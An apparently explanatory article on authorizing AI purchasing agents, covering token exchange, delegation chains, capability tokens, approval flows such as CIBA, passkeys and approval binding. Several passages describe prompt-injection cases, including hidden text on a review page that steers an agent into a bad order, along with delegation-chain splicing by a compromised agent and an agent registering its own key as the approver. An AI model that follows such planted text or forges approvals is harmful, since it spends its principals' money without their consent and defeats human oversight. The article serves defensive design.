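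Like other forms of federation, ID-JAG requires the supplier to already accept the company's identity provider for employee logins, which is more common among business software vendors than sensor suppliers. The supplier must also add support for the grant. WorkOS, which sells login tools to software companies, expects suppliers to face pressure to add it because Okta, an identity provider with more than 20,000 customers, includes the feature in its core login plans.

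A more basic gap is that ID-JAG doesn't have to identify the agent. The agent may send an actor token in step 2, but Parecki and colleagues leave its handling to future extensions. They warn that a program could combine Ana's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate what that agent may do. They also say that the registered client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. The text is a working-group draft from May 2026 that expires on 22 November.

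If the supplier's system then needs to call another company's system, it can't reuse the same ID-JAG. It can get a new one from an identity provider that the next company trusts, or use some other method.

### Narrowing permissions at each step

Suppose the purchasing agent now uses a comparison agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites and an ordering agent to place the order. Each agent should receive no more of Ana's authority than the agent that delegated to it has.

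Let *U* be everything Ana may do at her company, *G* what she granted to the purchasing agent, and *Pᵢ* the permissions of the agent at step *i*. The rule has two parts:

*P₁ ⊆ U ∩ G*

*Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ*

The first line limits the first agent to permissions that Ana both has and granted. The second limits each later agent to the permissions of the agent before it. So however long the chain gets, the last agent can't do anything that Ana could not do herself or did not grant.

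| | Permitted actions | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, under company rules (*U*) | Request quotes, place orders, cancel orders | €20,000, with Ben's consent for large orders |
| Ana's grant (*G*) | Request quotes, place orders | €10,000 |
| Purchasing agent (*P₁*) | Request quotes, place orders | €10,000 |
| Comparison agent (*P₂*) | Request quotes | None, because it may not order |
| Ordering agent (*P₂*) | Place orders | €10,000 |

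Both helpers are at step 2 because the purchasing agent delegates to each of them directly. If the ordering agent asked for permission to cancel an order, the server should refuse, because Ana did not grant that permission, even though she is allowed to cancel orders herself. If Ana had mistakenly granted the purchasing agent €30,000, its limit would be min(€20,000, €30,000) = €20,000.

The rule also affects how Ana should arrange her agents. If the purchasing agent delegated to the comparison agent, which then delegated to the ordering agent, the comparison agent would need permission to place €10,000 orders, because an agent can pass on only permissions it has. Yet its job is to read prices, and it is the agent most exposed to hostile web pages. The purchasing agent should instead delegate to each of the other two separately, as in the table.

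Total spending is harder to control than the size of each order. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three ordering agents, each with a limit of €10,000 per order. Each is within its parent's permissions, but together they could spend €30,000 on three orders, and more if they kept ordering. The company could give them total budgets of €4,000, €3,000 and €3,000, or have a central service track their combined spending. If the agents buy from three different suppliers, no supplier can track the total, because each sees only its own order.

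Broad tokens can also break the rule by accident. Jones and colleagues point out that a token listing several permissions and several services effectively requests every permission at every service. If an agent needs quotes from two suppliers but will order from only one, it needs three rights. A single token covering both permissions and both suppliers would add a fourth, the right to order from the other supplier. Separate tokens could grant only the three it needs.

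Even deciding whether one permission contains another can be difficult between companies. A program can easily check that €8,000 is less than €10,000, but each service defines its own permission names, so `orders` might include cancellations at one supplier and not at another. ID-JAG allows structured descriptions in place of simple names, so a supplier could define a field for the amount, but both sides would have to interpret that field the same way.

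Token exchange leaves all this to the server's policy and does not require a new token to be narrower than the old one. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) give the same narrowing condition for chains of agents, but only informally, and haven't tested it on a chain.

### How much of the chain the supplier can see

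When the ordering agent contacts the supplier, its token might name only Ana and the ordering agent. The supplier then can't tell that the purchasing agent was involved. If the supplier learned that someone had taken over the purchasing agent, it would not know which orders to stop. In a dispute, it would depend on Ana's company for the rest of the history.

Token exchange can preserve that history by placing one `act` field inside another:

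```
"sub": "ana@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "ordering-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The server's signature covers the whole token, so nobody can change the list without the supplier noticing. A supplier that trusts the server therefore has that server's account of who passed authority to whom. There are several things it does not have:

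- **Permission to act on the history.** Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, and the supplier must not use them in deciding whether to allow a request.
- **Evidence from the agents themselves.** The purchasing agent has not signed its own entry.
- **The permissions at each step.** Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, note that `act` captures only each actor's identity. The supplier sees the final permissions but can't check that every step narrowed them.
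- **Agents that influenced the order without delegating anything.** The comparison agent chose the product but passed no authority to the ordering agent, so it isn't in the list.

The list may even describe a delegation that never happened. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a report sent to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, describes a possible weakness that could let an attacker combine tokens from two real tasks in one exchange. For example, a compromised agent might submit Ana's token from the sensor purchase with an actor token from an unrelated job. A server that checks each token separately would find both valid and sign a new token linking two parties that had never worked together. The `may_act` field could prevent this if Ana's token included it and the server enforced it.

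Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose stronger evidence in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In the "verified" versions of the scheme, each agent signs a statement about its own step, and the server adds a hash linking that step to all earlier ones. An attacker could no longer insert an agent without that agent's key. The server should normally reject a statement more than about a minute old. Someone must keep the original signed statements to prove much later who took part, because the hashes alone are much weaker evidence.

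The scheme also lets a company choose how much of the chain each recipient sees. Prasad and colleagues give three examples:

- In an emergency repair to critical infrastructure, the system installing the fix needs to see that an engineer requested it and that an incident commander and a security officer approved it.
- In the review of a confidential acquisition, the chief executive may need to see more of the chain than the teams that contributed to it, some of which may not be allowed to know about each other.
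- In a bank's payment system, the fraud check may only need to know that the request came from the sanctions check.

Ana's supplier is probably most like the bank. It needs to know that the ordering agent is authorised to buy sensors for the company, and the company may prefer not to reveal how it organises its agents. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 17 December 2026 unless its authors renew it.

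### Capability tokens and signed histories

In both token exchange and ID-JAG, a server issues each new token. Two other designs let the supplier check a chain without contacting a server, but they check different things.

A **capability token** carries the permission itself. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) is one such system. In Ana's case, this kind of token would work roughly as follows:

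1. The company signs a statement that the holder of the purchasing agent's key may request quotes and place orders of up to €10,000.
2. The purchasing agent signs a second statement that the holder of the ordering agent's key may place orders of up to €10,000, but only for sensors.
3. The ordering agent signs the order and sends it with both statements.
4. The supplier checks that the right key signed each statement and that the second permission lies within the first.

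The purchasing agent can write the second statement without asking anyone. It could even write "up to €50,000", but the supplier would then reject the chain. The design therefore depends on the supplier understanding the permissions well enough to compare them correctly.

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) instead carries a record of how a person's instruction reached the current agent. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a token that starts with Ana's identity, a description of what she authorised, an expiry time and a session number. The issuer, in this case her company, signs these to produce the root signature. Each agent then adds an entry about what it is going to do, and a new signature covers everything so far:

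*signatureₙ = Sign(private key, root signature ‖ entry 1 ‖ … ‖ entry n−1 ‖ new entry)*

Each earlier entry includes its own signature. If someone changes entry 2 in a chain of five, the signatures on entries 2 to 5 all fail. To check the chain, the supplier needs only the issuer's 32-byte public key, the session number and the current time. The supplier checks the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the entries' numbering and signatures, the chain's maximum length and the session number. Ana's company would have to give the supplier the session number in advance by some other route.

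HDP does not enforce Ana's limits. The description of what she authorised can include a list of permitted tools, but its main part is free text such as "buy 400 sensors for under €10,000". Dalugoda leaves other software to decide whether an action fits that description. If the ordering agent bought 4,000 sensors, the HDP token could still pass all seven checks.

Dalugoda acknowledges another weakness in the first version. The issuer's key signs every entry, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a step but not that a particular agent took it. The supplier can check the chain offline, but to add an entry, an agent must contact the issuer or hold the issuer's private key, and an agent with that key could rewrite the whole chain. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

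Dalugoda also writes that removing an entry makes verification fail. This is true only if later entries remain, because their signatures cover the removed one. If someone removes the last two entries from a chain of five, the other three still form a valid chain, and none of the seven checks would reveal the loss.

| | Capability token | HDP, first version |
|---|---|---|
| What the chain contains | Permissions | A record of the instruction and the steps taken |
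| Who signs each step | The party that delegates | The issuer |
| What the supplier can check offline | Who delegated to whom, and that permissions never widened | That the issuer signed the record, and that it has not expired and belongs to this session |
| What the supplier can't check offline | Total spending, and whether someone has withdrawn a permission | The same, and which agent took each step |
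| Who applies Ana's limits | The supplier | Other software |
| Reported checking time | Under 1 ms in one system | Under 2 ms for ten steps |

The time for capability tokens comes from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, who cite tests of a system for agents that use MCP and A2A. Dalugoda gives no benchmark for HDP, but the estimate is plausible because checking eleven signatures at less than 0.1 ms each takes less than 1.1 ms.

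Size may be a bigger problem than speed. Dalugoda estimates that an HDP token with ten steps is 4–8 KB. Encoding it for a web request header adds a third, so the largest would reach nearly 11 KB. Common web servers reject headers above about 8 KB by default. HDP also lets the agent send a short reference to a stored token, but the supplier would then have to fetch it and could no longer work offline.

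Dalugoda considers HDP simpler to set up because, unlike UCAN, it does not require decentralized identifiers. But the capability token is more useful for deciding whether to accept an order, because the supplier can check the limits as well as the signatures. HDP is better suited to reconstructing events after the fact, and a company could use both.

### When a valid agent serves the wrong person

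None of these chains prevents the confused deputy problem, which arose earlier when Ana's agent read hidden instructions to order 4,000 sensors. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user without access to those records gave the compiler the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

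Hardy's remedy was the capability. The user would give the compiler the output file's name together with permission to write to it, so the compiler would not use its own authority for the user's output. This works well when a program can tell whose authority each action needs, but it helps less with Ana's agents. The comparison agent has no authority to order, so it can't pass any along with its recommendation. The ordering agent has to use its own authority to act on the recommendation and make the purchase.

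Suppose a reseller with unwanted stock hides text on a review page, telling AI agents that a discontinued sensor is the best choice. The comparison agent then recommends the sensor, and the ordering agent orders 400 from the supplier at €24 each, leaving Ana's company with a €9,600 order for sensors it can't use.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate three properties that help explain why the supplier's checks succeed:

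| Property | What it establishes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | This agent made the request | An impostor orders in the agent's name |
| Authorization-request binding | The authorization covers this particular request | Someone uses the authorization for 400 sensors to order 4,000 |
| Runtime execution binding | The system carried out the request that it had authorized | Someone changes the order after the check |

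A system can have the first without the second, or the first two without the third. For example, after a checking service approves an order for 400 sensors, the agent's software might still send a different one.

The order for discontinued sensors passes all three. The real ordering agent made the request, its permissions cover a €9,600 sensor order, and the supplier shipped exactly what the agent ordered. The trick happened earlier, while the agents were deciding what to buy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that their method proves that a request satisfies a policy but reveals nothing about the agent's reasoning or intent.

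Their prototype covers part of the first two properties. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Ana's agent could use one to show that an order was within its spending limit without revealing the limit, which could be useful in a price negotiation. The agent proves that it knows the secret behind its public identifier, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and its private attributes satisfy the policy. A gateway checks the proof and rejects any one-time number it has seen before.

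Over 20 runs, the prototype took an average of 352 ms to create a proof and 309 ms to check one, including software startup time. That delay is acceptable for a €10,000 order but could add up if an agent needed a new proof for every tool it used. Proving a whole plan once would take less time, but it would give the agent more room to depart from the plan.

The prototype does not address runtime execution, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that this kind of proof cannot do so alone. An agent creates the proof before it acts, so the proof can't control what happens next. They suggest adding remote attestation, a trusted execution environment or signed receipts for completed actions. Circumstances can also change after the gateway checks the proof. For example, the budget may be spent before the order goes through. And if someone writes the policy incorrectly, the agent can produce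 a valid proof for an order the company meant to forbid.

A supplier that checks the signature on an order for 400 sensors and ships from that same signed order doesn't have to trust the agent to carry out the right request. When one system approves an action and another performs it, it is harder to ensure that the action performed is the one that was approved.

Measures besides the spending limit can also reduce the damage a confused agent does. Keeping the comparison agent separate prevents hidden text on a web page from directly reaching the agent with authority to order, although the recommendation still reaches it. Prasad and colleagues require the server to confirm that an agent exchanging a token is one of the token's intended recipients, so an agent can't use a token meant for another. They say this reduces the risk of a confused deputy without eliminating it, and that a valid chain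 does not make a request safe. The recipient still has to check the request's contents.

The supplier can check that the product exists and the price is right, but it can't know that the sensors don't fit the company's machines. Someone at the company has to notice that before the order goes out.

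## Authenticating the approver through a central service

At Ana's company that person is Ben. Suppose he reads the order and types "yes" in the window where the agent asked him. That may satisfy the company, but the supplier still has only the words "approved by Ben", because the agent's software displayed the question, collected the answer and wrote the message.

### Why a "yes" in the agent's chat proves little

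Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval covers exactly the action that follows. A typed "yes" fails the first condition, as does a one-time code sent to an inbox the agent can read or a passkey on the laptop where the agent runs. A second proof of any kind helps only if the agent can't reach it.

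Approval steps are common. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval during a task. They also examined ten agent runtimes and found that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

*Agents of Chaos* describes two more failures. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the same unauthorised person in the same conversation. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email and tried to verify their owner by messaging the owner's Discord account, which was the account they had reason to doubt.

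*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that a remote service cannot reliably tell a person's approval from an agent's if everything the person sends passes through a machine the agent controls. It also proves that adding a separate trusted device helps only if the device can attest that it generated its own key.

Usually, the company's identity provider contacts Ben on his own phone and reports the result to the supplier. This works only if the supplier accepts the provider's statements, which requires the same kind of agreement as federation does.

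### Enrolling Ben and his passkey

The provider can recognise Ben later only if it links his name to a key at the start. Enrolment would normally have three steps:

1. **Identity.** Someone checks that the applicant really is Ben, for example by comparing his passport with his face.
2. **Passkey.** The provider sends a random challenge to Ben's phone. He unlocks the phone, which generates a key pair for the provider's web address and returns the public key.
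3. **Role.** The company records that Ben is the finance manager and what he may approve. South describes a standard called SCIM, which can update such records in other systems when the personnel department reports that someone has joined, changed jobs or left.

When Ben logs in, the provider sends a new challenge and his phone computes:

*signature = Sign(Ben's private key, authenticator data ‖ Hash(client data))*

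The client data contains the challenge and the site's address. The authenticator data records whether the phone checked a fingerprint, face or PIN, but Ben's fingerprint itself stays on his phone. The provider verifies the signature with the public key from step 2. It also checks the challenge, to reject old signatures, and the address, to reject signatures made on a fake login page.

The signature shows that someone who could unlock the phone used the key. If Ben's daughter knows his PIN, she can make an equally valid signature.

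Mistakes at enrolment are worse because they last. If the company skips the identity check, the provider may authenticate the wrong person for years, even if its own checks work correctly. If Ben enrols through a browser that an agent controls, the agent could register its own key under his name. The provider would detect this if it required evidence that Ben's phone generated the key, but many consumer passkeys come without such evidence. A company could instead give its approvers security keys and register the keys in person.

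A weak account recovery process can defeat even a strong passkey. Suppose Ben loses the phone that holds his passkey, and the help desk restores his access after asking only for his date of birth and employee number. An impostor who knows both could do the same and approve orders as Ben. If Ben registered a spare key at enrolment, he can avoid the help desk. Otherwise, the company should repeat the original identity check and cancel the old key. It could also suspend his power to approve large orders for a day, so that the real Ben has time to object.

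Some passkeys synchronise across a person's devices, which makes losing a phone much less serious. But their security depends partly on how Apple, Google or another company restores access to the account that synchronises them. A copy may also be on the laptop where Ben runs his own agent.

### Reaching Ben when he is somewhere else

An ordinary web login redirects the user's browser to the identity provider and back. This doesn't work if the request starts on Ana's laptop and Ben, who must approve it, is on a train. Payment companies had the same problem earlier. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* gives the example of someone who wants to authorise a payment at a fuel station, where the terminal is not their own device.

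Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, known as CIBA, separate the device where a request begins from the device on which the person consents. If the supplier makes the request, the sequence is:

1. The agent submits the order and names Ben as the approver.
2. The supplier authenticates itself to the company's identity provider and asks for Ben's consent. The request must contain exactly one hint about whom to contact, such as his email address.
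3. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a request number and an expiry time. In the standard's own example, the request expires after 120 seconds.
4. The provider sends a prompt to Ben's phone.
5. Ben logs in, for instance with his passkey, and approves or refuses.
6. If he approves, the provider gives the supplier an ID token that identifies him and an access token. If he refuses, the supplier gets an error. Once the supplier has exchanged the request number for tokens, the number no longer works.

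The supplier chooses in advance how to receive the result. In poll mode it checks with the provider repeatedly, by default no more than once every five seconds. In ping mode the provider notifies it when the result is ready to collect, and in push mode the provider sends the tokens directly.

#### Who should send the request

South and Otsuka and colleagues describe a version where the agent contacts the identity provider itself. The supplier then doesn't have to register with every customer's provider, but the agent receives the tokens. The agent can't forge them, but the ID token is addressed to the agent's software, so the supplier shouldn't accept it as a login to its own service. The access token specifies what the agent may do, but doesn't necessarily show that Ben agreed to this order. For a €10,000 order, registering with the customer's provider is probably worth the trouble, because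 the supplier gets Ben's answer without relying on the agent to deliver it.

#### What appears on the phone

With CIBA, both devices can show a short binding message, such as a random code. A driver can compare the code on the fuel pump with the one on their phone. Ben can't do this on the train unless Ana calls and reads him the code.

South suggests that binding messages can give users rich context about what an agent wants to do. This seems optimistic, because under the standard they should be short, use plain characters, and be meant for visual comparison. "€10,000, 400 sensors" might fit, but a full order would not. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, lists Rich Authorization Requests among the specifications its CIBA profile draws on. This OAuth extension adds structured details, which could include the whole order, though what Ben should see and sign is a separate problem.

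Another option is a user code, a secret that Ben must supply before the provider will send him a prompt. It prevents strangers who know his email address from filling his phone with requests. It works well at a bank counter, where the customer can tell the clerk the code. It suits an agent badly because the standard forbids the requesting software to store the code, so Ben would have to be available to supply it before each request as well as to answer the prompt afterward.

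#### How often agents can ask

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that CIBA cannot scale to the pace of autonomous agents. If 50 agents each sent Ben 20 requests a day and he spent 30 seconds on each, he would need 500 minutes, more than a full working day, and he would probably stop reading the requests long before then.

South is more positive because an agent can do other work while it waits, and users can answer when it suits them, provided the request hasn't expired. The supplier can ask for a longer expiry time, but the provider decides, and a two-minute request will expire while Ben is at lunch. CIBA is therefore reasonable for a few large orders but poor for hundreds of small ones, which need limits approved in advance.

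### Whether Ben may approve €10,000

A successful CIBA exchange shows that Ben consented, but not that he was authorized to approve the spending. If hidden text led the agent to name Carl, an intern, as the approver, and Carl tapped "approve", every step would still succeed, and the supplier would hold a genuine ID token for someone with no authority to spend €10,000.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose keeping authority in a separate record. All five work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. They describe a design but report no tests of it. An organisation records who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and during what period, as well as when several people must agree. Each change creates a new version, so an auditor can find out what Ben was allowed to do on the day he approved an order.

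In the paper's example, Jane, a finance director, can approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane and a second authorised person must approve that exact payment. Their approval covers only this payment, so the agent's own limit is still $5,000 the next day.

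For Ana's company, a record of this kind might contain the following rules.

| Rule | Possible entry | Effect on the sensor order |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Ben may approve orders of up to €20,000 | His approval is enough |
| Two-person approval | Orders above €15,000 also need Dana, the finance director | Dana isn't needed |
| Substitute | Dana may act for Ben from 3 to 14 August | Her approval counts only between those dates |
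| Conflict of interest | Nobody may approve their own request or buy from a business they own | Ana can't approve the order, and neither can Ben if he owns the supplier |

A computer can enforce the spending limit and the dates, and check that the requester and the approver are different people. It can't check for a conflict of interest, such as Ben's brother owning the supplier, unless somebody declares it. Two-person approval also assumes that the two people act independently. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not stop authorised people from colluding. Two-person approval would give little protection if one assistant could unlock both Ben's phone and Dana's.

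They also keep identity separate from authority. If Ben's passport expires, the company has weaker evidence that he is Ben, but he is still the finance manager.

The record can also control total spending, because the design reserves money before it authorises a payment. Suppose two $4,000 payment requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the agent's monthly allowance remains. The first request reserves $4,000 and the second fails, whereas both would pass if each only read the balance. The same method could cap the combined spending of several ordering agents if they all had to use the same record.

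The supplier also needs to know how old its information is. Blackburn and colleagues accept a saved statement only if:

*current time − time of the statement ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the policy)*

If the limits were 60 and 15 minutes, a statement from 20 minutes ago would be too old because it exceeds the 15-minute limit. The design requires a live check for high-risk payments, such as a large payment to a new payee.

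### Using the approver's face

A passkey can't distinguish Ben from someone else who can unlock his phone, so some researchers want to tie authentication more closely to his body. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes a system called BIND, which combines a picture of the person's face with the identity of an agent and the task it may perform.

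It relies on an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits to a message so that software can recover the message even if some bits change.

1. Software encrypts the agent's identifier and permitted task, then encodes the result as a string of bits, *A*.
2. A camera photographs Ben, and software converts his face into a string of the same length, *b′*.
3. The software computes *S = b′ ⊕ A*, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. The agent receives *S* as part of its delegation token.
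4. When the agent presents the token, an identity service combines *S* with the string *b* that it saved when Ben enrolled:

*b ⊕ S = A ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)*

If both pictures show Ben, *b* and *b′* differ in relatively few places, and the code can correct the errors and recover *A*. In one of the main settings, it tolerates errors in about 14% of the bits, or roughly 430 of 3,072. A stranger's face should produce too many errors for the code to correct. After a successful recovery, a token service decrypts the agent's identifier and task and issues ordinary credentials.

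Benjamin and colleagues tested this on three standard collections of face photographs, with three existing face-recognition models. They varied the code, its settings and the length of the agent's data. In their main result, the system accepted 96% of the pairs showing the same person (the true match rate) and none of the pairs showing different people. The table gives the results for the same model and code settings on all three collections.

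| Photographs | 1,024 bits of agent data: true / false matches | 4,096 bits: true / false matches |
|---|---|---|
| CFP-FF | 96.0% / 0% | 84.8% / 0% |
| LFW-a | 93.3% / 0.12% | 84.3% / 0% |
| Multi-PIE | 89.2% / 0% | 75.5% / 0% |

Even in the best case, the system would turn Ben away about one time in 25, which is annoying but tolerable if he can try again. False matches matter more, and a looser setting raised them to as much as 7.8%. The result of no false matches also calls for some caution. The rates on CFP-FF move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind, and zero errors in 500 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 0.5%. The tests used existing photographs, so they also didn't test whether the system would resist a deepfake held up to the camera.

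BIND is considerably less private than a passkey. A passkey keeps Ben's face data on his phone, whereas BIND's identity service stores his template, *b*, unencrypted. Benjamin and colleagues say that other techniques could protect the template, and leave a rigorous security analysis for later.

Besides exposing Ben's face, a stolen template may let a thief forge his delegation. The thief could combine *b* with a string *A* for their own agent, and the result would satisfy the equation above. A dishonest employee of the identity service could do the same. This undermines the claim that Ben could not later deny having authorised an agent. Until these problems are solved, a passkey on a phone that only Ben can unlock looks like the better choice.

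### Letting the supplier decide what is enough

An identity provider usually makes one decision, that Ben has logged in, and every relying party gets the same answer. MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, proposes that people collect several kinds of evidence and that each relying party decide which combination it needs. His service handles ten kinds, including a government identity check, a company login, a passkey, a live interview and years of activity on GitHub. The person chooses what to reveal, and the relying party applies its own rule to that selection:

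*policy(evidence revealed) = accept or reject*

The supplier could ask for a passkey and a company login for a €500 order. For €10,000, it might add a government identity check and evidence that the person is an officer of a verified company. xChk assigns the organisations behind the evidence one of four levels, from unverified to "officer bound", and requires the highest level to complete an approval marked as legally binding. This comes closer to establishing authority than most login systems do, but Ben's company would still have to supply his exact spending limit.

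xChk also handles approvals. It notifies a preferred approver through a service such as Slack or WhatsApp, and asks more people if the first doesn't answer in time. Whoever approves must use a passkey. The agent then has about 15 minutes to carry out the approved action. Asking more people is helpful when Ben is on holiday, but it also gives an attacker more people to fool, and it is safe only if everyone on the list has the necessary authority.

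The approach would be most useful where no employer's provider exists. If Ana bought a sensor for her own workshop, nobody could look her up in a company directory, but she could still present a passkey and an identity check. She wouldn't need to prove a role, because she would be spending her own money. South regards the OAuth consent page as the main mechanism for consumer agents, and a shop could also register a customer's passkey directly. Account recovery is harder to secure for consumers than for employees, because many shops restore accounts by email and many people let their agents read their email.

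**An approver may work for another company.** Suppose a client is paying for the sensors, and the client's finance manager, Eva, has to agree. Ana's company could give Eva a guest account, but it might not hear if she lost her job. It is safer to have her own employer's identity provider authenticate her, because its records would show that she had left, but the supplier or Ana's company would have to accept that provider. xChk has policies for approvals across organisations, but the client would still have to specify how much Eva may approve.

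There is little evidence of how well xChk works in practice. MacGuire documents one outside website that uses its login, the source code is private, and nobody has conducted a formal user study. xChk's approval records use a code computed with a secret key instead of a public-key signature. Anyone who has the key can create valid records as well as check them, so a record would be weak evidence in a dispute between the supplier and Ana's company.

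### One provider or several

A system with a single provider is easier to run because Ben enrols once, the company cancels his access in one place, and the supplier has one set of keys to check. But every approval then depends on that provider.

During an outage, Ben can't approve anything through the provider even if he has his phone. A recent saved statement could confirm his role, but not that he agrees to a new order. Blackburn and colleagues' system holds or rejects a payment when it can't obtain the required evidence. The alternative, an emergency procedure such as a phone call to the supplier, may save an urgent order. But if that procedure is easier for attackers to exploit than the normal route, they have a reason to cause an outage.

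A **compromised provider** is more dangerous. In CIBA, the provider checks Ben's passkey signature, and the supplier sees only the provider's token. An intruder who controls the provider could issue a token without contacting Ben, register a new passkey in his name or raise his spending limit. MacGuire says a relying party cannot detect a compromise of the provider's database or signing secret by checking tokens alone. Blackburn and colleagues likewise list a compromised issuer among the remaining risks. The supplier would be better protected if it also received a signature from Ben's own key and had obtained his public key from a source other than the provider.

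Using several providers can help with either problem, depending on how they are used. Suppose two providers fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of being unavailable when Ben needs it and a 1% chance of being under an intruder's control.

| Supplier's rule | Chance that Ben can't approve | Chance that an intruder can approve as Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | About 2% |
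| Both of two | About 2% | 0.01% |

Accepting either provider makes outages rare, but an intruder then needs to compromise only one of them. Requiring both makes intrusion harder and outages more common. Real providers may share a cloud host or a help desk, in which case adding a second helps less than these figures suggest.

For most orders from Ana's company, its own provider is probably enough, because the company knows Ben's role and already depends on that provider for everything else. For an unusually large order, it would make sense to require a second, separate proof, even if it causes some delay. A shop that sells to the public has to accept several providers or turn customers away, so it should set a minimum standard for enrolment and recovery to prevent an impostor from choosing the provider whose help desk is easiest to deceive.

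## Tying an approval to the exact action

Suppose the identity provider has authenticated Ben correctly, the company's records show that he may approve orders of up to €20,000, and he has tapped "approve". The supplier still needs to know what he approved. If his approval identifies only Ana's agent or its current session, the agent could use the same approval to order 400 sensors today and 800 tomorrow.

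Some products offer such broad approvals. Microsoft's *RM570434* (2026), a roadmap entry for the agent-building product Copilot Studio, describes a setting that makes an agent pause before it uses a chosen tool. A person can approve that one call, approve "for the session", or refuse. Approving for the session presumably lets the tool's later calls run without asking again. That may be fine for closing support tickets, but the entry also mentions processing payments, where the details of each call matter.

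It also matters who reports the user's answer. One of Microsoft's programming toolkits lets developers mark the functions that need approval. The application that calls the agent then has to ask the user and pass the answer back, so an outsider has to trust that application to report the answer accurately.

### Dynamic linking

Payment regulators faced this problem before agents existed. EU technical standards from 2018, as Kodathala and colleagues summarise them, require that a person authorising a remote payment see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be linked to both. Under this rule, called dynamic linking, the code becomes invalid if either changes. If Ben approved a €10,000 payment to the supplier and malware changed the amount to €12,000, his code would no longer work.

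An order has more details than a payment. The same €10,000, paid to the same supplier, could buy 400 sensors at €25 each or 4,000 at €2.50 each that don't fit the company's machines. The supplier could deliver them to the company or to a stranger. Dynamic linking would not distinguish these orders, so an approval for an agent has to cover every detail that matters.

Even for payments, Blackburn and colleagues tie the approval to much more than the amount and payee, such as the source and destination accounts, the fees and the period when the payment is valid. They describe two failures that can happen without an agent. Two people may approve payment details on a screen that differ from those in the file the company sends to its bank, or a payee's account number may change after someone has approved the invoice.

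### Building a bound approval

Approval binding makes an approval valid only for the exact action, or the exact limits, that the approver signed. Suppose Ana's company runs an approval service on a machine that the agent can't control, and the supplier has already obtained Ben's public key from a source it trusts. The order could then go through in six steps:

1. **Write the order in one standard form.** The agent proposes the order. The service adds an identifier, a random number that works only once, and an expiry time, and stores the result:

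```
{
  "action": "place-order",
  "approval_id": "A-1207",
  "deliver_to": "company.example/main-site",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T16:00:00Z",
  "item": "sensor-S40",
  "nonce": "9f2c...",
  "quantity": 400,
  "supplier": "supplier.example",
  "total_eur": "10000.00",
  "unit_price_eur": "25.00"
}
```

2. **Hash it.** The service computes *h = SHA-256(order in standard form)*.
3. **Ask Ben.** The service sends the order to Ben's phone, which displays it.
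4. **Sign.** Ben unlocks his passkey. At an ordinary login, the passkey would sign a random challenge. Here the challenge is *h*:

*signature = Sign(Ben's private key, authenticator data ‖ Hash(client data containing h))*

5. **Verify.** The service sends the supplier the stored order, the signature and the data that the signature covers. The supplier hashes the order itself and compares the result with the *h* that Ben signed. It checks the signature with Ben's public key, and checks that his phone verified his fingerprint, face or PIN, that the approval hasn't expired, and that nobody has used the random number before.
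6. **Execute only the stored order.** The supplier records the number as used and ships from the copy it has just checked. It doesn't accept another version from the agent.

Suppose someone changes the quantity to 4,000 and the total to €100,000 after Ben has signed. The supplier hashes the altered order and gets a different value, *h′*. The data from Ben's phone still contains *h*, so the supplier rejects the order. If the attacker also replaces *h* with *h′* in that data, the hashes match, but Ben's signature no longer matches the data, and the attacker can't make a new signature without Ben's private key. Sending the genuine order again also fails, because the supplier has already recorded its number.

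Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) warn in *SUDP*, a protocol for letting agents use secrets without holding them, that an ambiguous format can defeat the binding even if the hash function is perfect. Two different orders might produce the same bytes, or the two ends might encode the same order differently. A quantity written as "4.000", for instance, means four to an English reader and four thousand to a German one. A common choice of standard form is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the sequence of fields, the spacing and the number format. It doesn't define what a field means, so both companies also have to agree on that.

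Step 6 prevents a change between the check and the purchase. Microsoft (2026) published a sample assistant in August that works similarly. Before opening an incident ticket in a mock ticket system, the assistant records a pending action and returns a preview. A separate part of the program carries out that action only after the same signed-in person confirms it. For Ana's order, the confirmation has to come from Ben, not from the person who started the agent.

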